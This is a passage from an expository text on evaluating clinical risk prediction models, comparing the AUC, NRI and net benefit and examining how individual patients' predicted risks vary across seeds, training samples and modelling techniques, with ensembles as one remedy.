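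Yet adding HDL cholesterol to the model changed the estimated risk of many women. Cook sorted the women into four risk categories, with boundaries at 5%, 10% and 20%. About a third of those with an estimated risk between 5% and 20% in the model without HDL moved to another category when HDL was added. The observed event rates fitted the new categories better for all but 6 of the 1,920 women who moved.

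Pencina and colleagues objected to this way of counting. If 100 people move to the category above 20% and 25 of them have an event, they argued, the move was right for those 25 and wrong for the other 75. They proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which treats the two groups separately:

NRI = (share moving up − share moving down, among people with the event) + (share moving down − share moving up, among people without it)

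Pencina and colleagues tested the net reclassification improvement (NRI) on 3,264 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 183 of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Adding HDL cholesterol to the model raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Among people who developed the disease, 29 moved to a higher risk category and 7 moved to a lower one. Among the others, 174 moved down and 173 moved up. The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001). Pencina and colleagues suggested that an AUC gain of 0.01 might still be meaningful, although they thought the AUC should remain the first criterion.

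The objection to Cook is only partly fair. Someone with a 25% risk belongs in the category above 20% whether or not the event later happens, and a doctor has to decide before knowing whether it will. But the objection is correct that counting the people who change category does not measure benefit.

#### Problems with reclassification indices

*The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* shows that the NRI is likely to be positive on a large test set even when the new marker carries no information, and calls this result alarming. Pepe and Janes (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, report a comparison on 9,581 independent cases in which adding a group of markers lowered the AUC by 0.012. The version of the NRI that counts every change in predicted risk was still 0.129 (p < 0.001).

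Poorly calibrated models may also appear better on the NRI, according to *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*. In its simulation, even the model that had generated the data could be "improved" without any new information. Van Calster and colleagues call the NRI invalid for this kind of reason, since a good measure should not, on average, favour a wrong model over the correct one.

Cook's and Pencina's published tables contain enough detail to calculate net benefit instead. In the Framingham data, at a threshold of 20%, adding HDL cholesterol to the model found 11 more people who developed the disease and produced five more false positives. The gain in net benefit is (11 − 5/4) / 3,264, or 0.0030. The NRI of 0.121 looks much larger, partly because most of it is a proportion of the 183 people who developed the disease, rather than of all 3,264 people tested.

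In the Women's Health Study, the same calculation at a threshold of 10% gives a gain of 0.0008, or one more woman correctly identified for about every 1,300 tested. HDL cholesterol is cheap to measure, so this gain may well be worth having. But it is much less striking than a third of women changing category, and it may be slightly too high if Cook used the same women to fit and test the models.

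By 2012, some of the original participants in the debate had moved towards net benefit. In *Assessing the incremental value*, Steyerberg, Pencina and colleagues (2012) recommend net benefit over the AUC for markers meant to support decisions.

#### Gains from a high baseline

*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* points out that a useful marker raises the AUC less when the existing model is already good. The table shows how much less for a hypothetical marker that has an AUC of 0.64 by itself and is independent of everything already in the model. It assumes bell-shaped scores, accurate risks, and an outcome rate and threshold of 10%.

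| AUC without the marker | Gain in AUC | Gain in net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.0056 |
| 0.85 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.0011 |

Adding the same marker to a model with an AUC of 0.95 raises AUC about a tenth as much as adding it to a model with an AUC of 0.70, but raises net benefit about a fifth as much. A small gain in AUC is therefore worth more when the baseline is high. It is still a small gain, because a model that already ranks patients well has little room to improve.

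Other small gains make no visible difference to decisions. In *Longitudinal trajectory characteristics of the erythropoietin resistance index*, a study of dialysis patients, adding a measure of resistance to an anaemia drug raised the AUC for predicting death from 0.751 to 0.753 but hardly changed the net benefit at most thresholds.

### Choosing the smallest worthwhile gain

In classical decision theory, any gain in net benefit is worth having, and statistical significance is irrelevant. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing between two bus routes home. If one route has averaged 30 minutes and the other 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference is not significant.

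The comparison leaves out the money and effort needed to replace a clinical model, and the estimated gain may be wrong. Suppose that A and B disagree on nine of the 100 deaths and 60 of the 900 survivors. The gain of 0.0021 would then have a standard error of about 0.003 from the sampling of test patients alone, so a hospital might reasonably keep A until it had more evidence.

One way to set a minimum is to ask how many patients doctors would be willing to test to find one more true positive without any extra false positives. The number they would have to test is called the test tradeoff, and it equals 1 divided by the gain in net benefit. For B, it is 1/0.0021, or about 470 patients.

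*How to interpret a small increase in AUC* (Baker, Schuit and colleagues, 2014) applies this approach to a model for women in labour. The model predicts which women will need an unplanned operative delivery, so that those women can consider an early caesarean section. Adding measurements taken during labour raised the AUC by 0.02, and the test tradeoff was 68 to 124 women, depending on the threshold. Baker and colleagues judged this acceptable because collecting the data was non-invasive. If the measurements had required a risky procedure, the same gain might not have been worthwhile.

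The four examples show how loosely the AUC gain is related to the test tradeoff:

| Comparison | Gain in AUC | Threshold | Patients tested per extra true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements during labour (Baker and colleagues) | 0.02 | A range | 68 to 124 |
| HDL cholesterol, Framingham (Pencina and colleagues) | 0.012 | 6% | 290 |
| | | 20% | 330 |
| HDL cholesterol, Women's Health Study (Cook) | 0.01 | 5% | 1,800 |
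| | | 10% | 1,300 |
| | | 20% | 5,100 |
| B instead of A (invented) | 0.006 | 10% | 470 |

Adding HDL cholesterol to the model raised the AUC by about the same amount in both heart studies, but the test tradeoff was at least four times as large in the Women's Health Study, partly because those women had a lower risk and so had fewer events to predict.

The research group could use the same reasoning to choose an equivalence margin before seeing its results. If B only requires new software, the hospital might accept a test tradeoff of 2,000 patients, equivalent to a net benefit gain of 0.0005. If B requires an extra blood test, it might accept no more than 200 patients, a gain of 0.005. With bell-shaped scores and a 10% threshold, these limits correspond to AUC gains of about 0.003 and 0.026. The intensive-care study's margin of ±0.01 would therefore be too wide for the new software and stricter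 than necessary for the blood test.

There is no agreed minimum for a worthwhile gain in AUC. In the course notes *SISCER 2023 Module 5*, Kerr asks how anyone could tell whether an increase is "enough" when the AUC is not clinically meaningful. Van Calster and colleagues likewise state that there is no AUC above which a model can be called useful.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended that researchers report four essentials: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation.

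The TRIPOD+AI statement by Collins and colleagues is a 27-item reporting checklist for regression and machine learning models, and replaces the 2015 version. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a companion tool for judging a study's quality and risk of bias. A paper can follow all of this guidance and still report a gain too small to matter, but its readers would be much more likely to notice.

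### AUCs just above 0.80

Many papers judge AUCs by round numbers instead of a clinical standard. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found papers that use thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to label AUCs "acceptable", "good" and "excellent", though an AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" in one paper and "good" in another. They found no clear origin or scientific basis for these thresholds.

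One team suspected that researchers were adjusting their analyses to push AUCs past thresholds such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. To test this, the team used a program to extract 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of 96,986 papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. They plotted the values in steps of 0.01, leaving out confidence interval limits, and compared the result with a smooth curve. There were clearly too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, a pattern that nothing about diseases or patients would produce.

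White and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to authors, rather than to journals rejecting papers with lower AUCs, because they found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact. Their program extracted some AUCs incorrectly, and the abstracts may have left out less favourable results that appeared in the full papers. The study also does not show which individual AUCs are inflated.

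White and colleagues list choosing the "best" random seed among the ways to inflate an AUC. When a model's AUC is just below a boundary, a little luck is enough to push it over. Suppose that a procedure's AUC averages 0.797 over many runs on a test set, with an SD of 0.0045, the same as A's. A single run has a 25% chance of exceeding 0.80, and the best of five runs has a 77% chance.

Crossing 0.80 has no special importance for patients, so a real gain in AUC from 0.797 to 0.803 matters about as much as one from 0.791 to 0.797. At another hospital, the AUC could easily be 0.05 higher or lower. If a paper's main claim is that a new model reaches 0.80, readers can check how many models and seeds the researchers tried and whether they published their analysis plan in advance.

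## Stable AUC with unstable predictions for individual patients

Two of B's trained models could have the same AUC, calibration and net benefit and still classify different patients as high risk. If the hospital installs one of them, the random seed partly determines who gets treated.

The seven made-up patients from the start of the text illustrate this. Run 1 gives them their original scores. Run 2 shuffles those scores among patients with the same outcome.

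| Patient | Outcome | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Died | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Died | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Survived | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Survived | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Survived | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Survived | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Both runs have an AUC of 0.79, because swapping scores among the patients who died, or among the survivors, does not change the AUC. Run 1 ranks patient 3 too low and patient 4 too high, while run 2 ranks patient 1 too low and patient 7 too high. At a threshold of 0.50, each run flags two patients who died and one who survived. Only patient 2 is flagged in both runs, so the decision for four of the seven patients depends on the run.

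In a real test set, most of the changes cancel, though not exactly, because the AUC averages over thousands of pairs. A single patient's predicted risk isn't averaged this way, so its changes don't cancel. In the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, the predicted risk for an average radiograph ranged over 43 percentile points across the 50 runs.

### Who gets onto the high-risk list

A care manager who can phone only 100 patients a month needs to know which 100 are at the highest risk. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, tested how much such a list depends on the training run. They used Stanford health records of about 1.6 million people to predict each adult's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 30 days. In three other tasks, they predicted admissions for chronic lung disease,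 diabetes and heart failure. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression ten times each on the same data.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists as the number of patients on both divided by the number on either. Two lists of 100 with 80 patients in common have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. By this measure, the neural network's lists overlapped less than the logistic regression's in every task and at every list length. Short lists overlapped least, so instability matters most where staff can help the fewest people. On lists of 30 patients, the gender balance varied by 10 percentage points, or about three patients, across the ten networks.

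They also compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of patients in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For emergency admissions, tau averaged 0.931 between two neural networks and 0.965 between two logistic regressions. Ignoring ties, two networks ordered 3.4% of pairs differently, and two regressions about 1.8%. For diabetes admissions, the figures were about 21% for the networks and about 5% for the regressions. Yet the network had the higher AUC for diabetes (0.892 versus 0.827), although the test set probably had only about 80 such admissions.

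The logistic regressions probably differed from run to run because Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained them with an optimiser that takes patients in random batches. Such an optimiser can stop at slightly different points near the same minimum of the loss function.

A patient's predicted risk can also vary widely between runs in intensive care. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 networks to predict death in hospital, changing only the seed. The networks had a mean AUC of 0.862 (SD 0.003) and were well calibrated overall. For some patients, however, the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. That gap is between the two most extreme of 200 runs, so two randomly chosen runs would usually differ by much less.

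Dusenberry and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each network so that it would detect 70% of deaths. The networks all classified some patients the same way but gave conflicting classifications for others. A patient's average risk did not determine how much the predictions varied, so a doctor with only one model's output cannot tell which predictions are unstable.

### Measuring the instability

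Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures. Both require training the model many times and recording every run's prediction for every patient. One is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks:

interval width = 97.5th percentile − 2.5th percentile

The other is the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that put the patient on different sides of the treatment threshold. If m of B runs put the patient at or above the threshold:

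flip rate = 2m(B − m) / [B(B − 1)]

With 100 runs, the flip rate is 0 if all the runs agree, is 0.18 if 90 of them flag the patient, and reaches its maximum of about 0.51 if they split evenly.

Miller and Blume trained each model 100 times on simulated data and again on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. In the heart attack data, the neural networks' predicted risks varied more than those of logistic regression in every comparison. The range of predictions was widest for high-risk patients. Much of this variation did not change any decisions, because the treatment threshold was about 7%. For example, a patient whose predicted risk ranges from 30% to 50% is above the threshold in every run, although a doctor might discuss a 30% risk with the family differently from a 50% risk.

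Miller and Blume chose models with similar accuracy and cross-entropy, which measures the misfit between predicted risks and outcomes, but did not match them on AUC. In the heart attack data, similar accuracy is weak evidence that models are equally good, because predicting survival for everyone would be 93% accurate.

### A new seed or a new training sample

Predictions also change when developers train the model on different patients, even if the model is a logistic regression that gives identical results with every seed.

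In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) measure the instability of individual predictions by bootstrapping the training patients. They repeat every step of model building on each bootstrap sample and apply the new model to the original patients. They recommend at least 200 repetitions. For each patient, they calculate the average absolute difference between the new predictions and the original one, and the share of new models that would change the decision for that patient.

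They applied this to a logistic regression with seven predictors, also using the GUSTO-I data. With all 40,830 patients, the new predictions differed from the original by an average of 0.003. With a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 0.032, and a patient with an original predicted risk of 50% could get a new prediction anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Miller and Blume measured both kinds of instability in their simulation. The table gives the average interval width for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

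| Model | 500 training patients, new sample | 500 training patients, new seed only | 5,000 training patients, new sample | 5,000 training patients, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, optimiser without randomness | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, optimiser with random batches | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
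| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Miller and Blume describe the two sources as comparable in size for neural networks. That is fair only for the larger training set, where changing the seed produced intervals 54% to 60% as wide as changing the sample did. With 500 training patients, the figure was about 28%. Each seed-only result also comes from a single training set, and another might have given a different width.

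They attribute the networks' instability mainly to their flexibility, but the optimiser also matters. With 5,000 training patients, logistic regression trained on random batches was more sensitive to the seed than either network. Switching to an optimiser without randomness eliminated that sensitivity. The simulation also favours logistic regression because the outcomes came from a logistic model, so a network's flexibility was of little use.

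### Similar AUCs from different techniques

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues at University Medical Center Utrecht compared models built with different techniques instead of different seeds. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) used data on 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot that usually forms in the leg), of whom 1,146 had one. Logistic regression, ridge regression (a version that shrinks the weights) and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84 with the same six predictors.

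Because a missed clot can be fatal, the study used a threshold of only 2%. One patient's predicted risk was 1.1% with logistic regression, 1.2% with the neural network and 2.8% with ridge regression, so the decision depended on the technique. Across all patients, the three models behaved very differently at this threshold:

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% |
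| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% |

Ridge regression flagged every patient in the study, so its result for that one patient is no surprise. The neural network's lowest risks were instead too low. About 5% of the patients it gave a risk below 2% had a clot, although Yusufujiang and colleagues describe it as well calibrated. Much of the disagreement at this threshold therefore comes from poor calibration at low risks, which developers can detect and often correct. The models were also scored on the same patients used to develop them, so they may do worse on new ones.

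### Averaging the runs

The main remedy for instability between seeds is an ensemble. For the seven made-up patients, averaging the two runs gives risks of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.65 for those who died, and 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40 for the survivors. All 12 pairs are in the right order, so the ensemble has an AUC of 1, although each run has an AUC of 0.79. Averaging helps here because the two runs made different mistakes.

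Zech and colleagues divided their 50 chest X-ray networks into five groups of ten and averaged the predictions within each group. This reduced the mean coefficient of variation (the SD of a radiograph's predicted risk divided by its mean) from 0.543 to 0.169. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them should divide the SD by √10, which would give a coefficient of 0.172. Halving the remaining variation would take 40 networks per average.

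The effect on AUC is usually much smaller than in the made-up example. The 200 intensive-care networks had a mean AUC of 0.8623, and their ensemble had 0.8643. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues built ten ensembles of ten networks for emergency admissions. The mean AUC stayed at 0.911, but Kendall's tau rose from 0.931 to 0.980.

Authors should report an ensemble's AUC separately from the mean over runs, because the ensemble's AUC applies only if the hospital installs all the models. If the research group compared an ensemble of B's models with the mean of A's, part of B's lead could also come from averaging predictions. In the intensive-care study, this averaging alone raised the AUC by 0.002, a third of the 0.006 gain in the worked example.

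The SD between single runs does not apply to the ensemble either, so developers have to train several ensembles to measure how much an ensemble varies. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues needed 100 networks for this and did it for only one of their four tasks because of the computation required.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computing to train and run as a single network, and ten times as much storage. Each of the intensive-care networks had 6.2 million weights, so ten would have 62 million. Dusenberry and colleagues also tested a smaller alternative, one network with 7.2 million parameters in which some weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Drawing new weights for each prediction gave a similar spread of risks for the patients they compared, with an AUC of 0.861.

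Averaging a patient's predicted risk can also hide how much it varies between runs. An average risk of 30% could come from ten runs that all predict about 30%, or from five that predict 5% and five that predict 55%. Dusenberry and colleagues therefore warn against giving doctors the average without the spread.

An ensemble does not remove the instability due to the training sample, because all its members learn from the same patients. In Miller and Blume's simulation, even an unlimited ensemble of the two-layer network would narrow the interval only from 0.49 to 0.47 with 500 training patients, and from 0.15 to 0.12 with 5,000. This assumes that each new training sample also came with a new seed and that the variances due to the sample and the seed add up.

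### Should stability decide between models with equal AUCs?

Miller and Blume argue that when models predict about equally well, stability for individual patients should be a primary criterion for choosing between them. A patient's treatment should depend on the patient's condition, not on the random seed used in training. If a simpler model performs as well as a neural network, choosing the more stable of the two does not reduce average performance.

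The objection is that a stable model can make the same errors in every run. A model that gives every patient the same risk is perfectly stable but useless. Its AUC of 0.5 would show this, but two models can have equal AUCs even if one of them doubles every patient's predicted risk, or underestimates the risk for the same group of patients in every run. Miller and Blume acknowledge that simpler models may have larger systematic errors.

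Stability can also depend on how many choices the developers hold fixed. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression for ovarian cancer on 100 different samples and applied each version to the same 100 patients. With 400 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 0.22 on average. With 10,000 synthetic training patients modelled on real ones, the span fell to 0.04, which looks very stable.

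Barreñada and colleagues then varied choices on which competent researchers might differ, such as the type of model, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the training patients. They tried 594 combinations with 100 samples each, for a total of 59,400 models. With 10,000 training patients, the average span of a patient's predictions was now 0.39. The mean AUC was still 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so some of the disagreement came from differences in model quality.

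Unstable predictions are therefore stronger evidence against a model than stable predictions are for it. If two runs with the same predictors give a patient risks of 10% and 40%, at least one is wrong by 15 percentage points or more. Even if every run gives 10%, that risk could still be wrong.

The practical harm also depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the hospital never retrains it, the same patient data always produce the same predicted risk. The harm arises when the hospital updates the model, or when two hospitals train their own versions and treat similar patients differently. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a benefit to patients as a group is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful one would treat some individuals differently. That is a good reason to use a model despite its instability, but not a reason to choose one equally useful model over another.

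Stability is a reasonable tie-breaker when calibration and net benefit are also similar, provided the comparison is between the versions a hospital would install. In the Stanford study, logistic regression ranked patients more consistently than a single neural network. But the ensemble of ten networks was more consistent than either, and its AUC was 0.911, compared with 0.905 for logistic regression.
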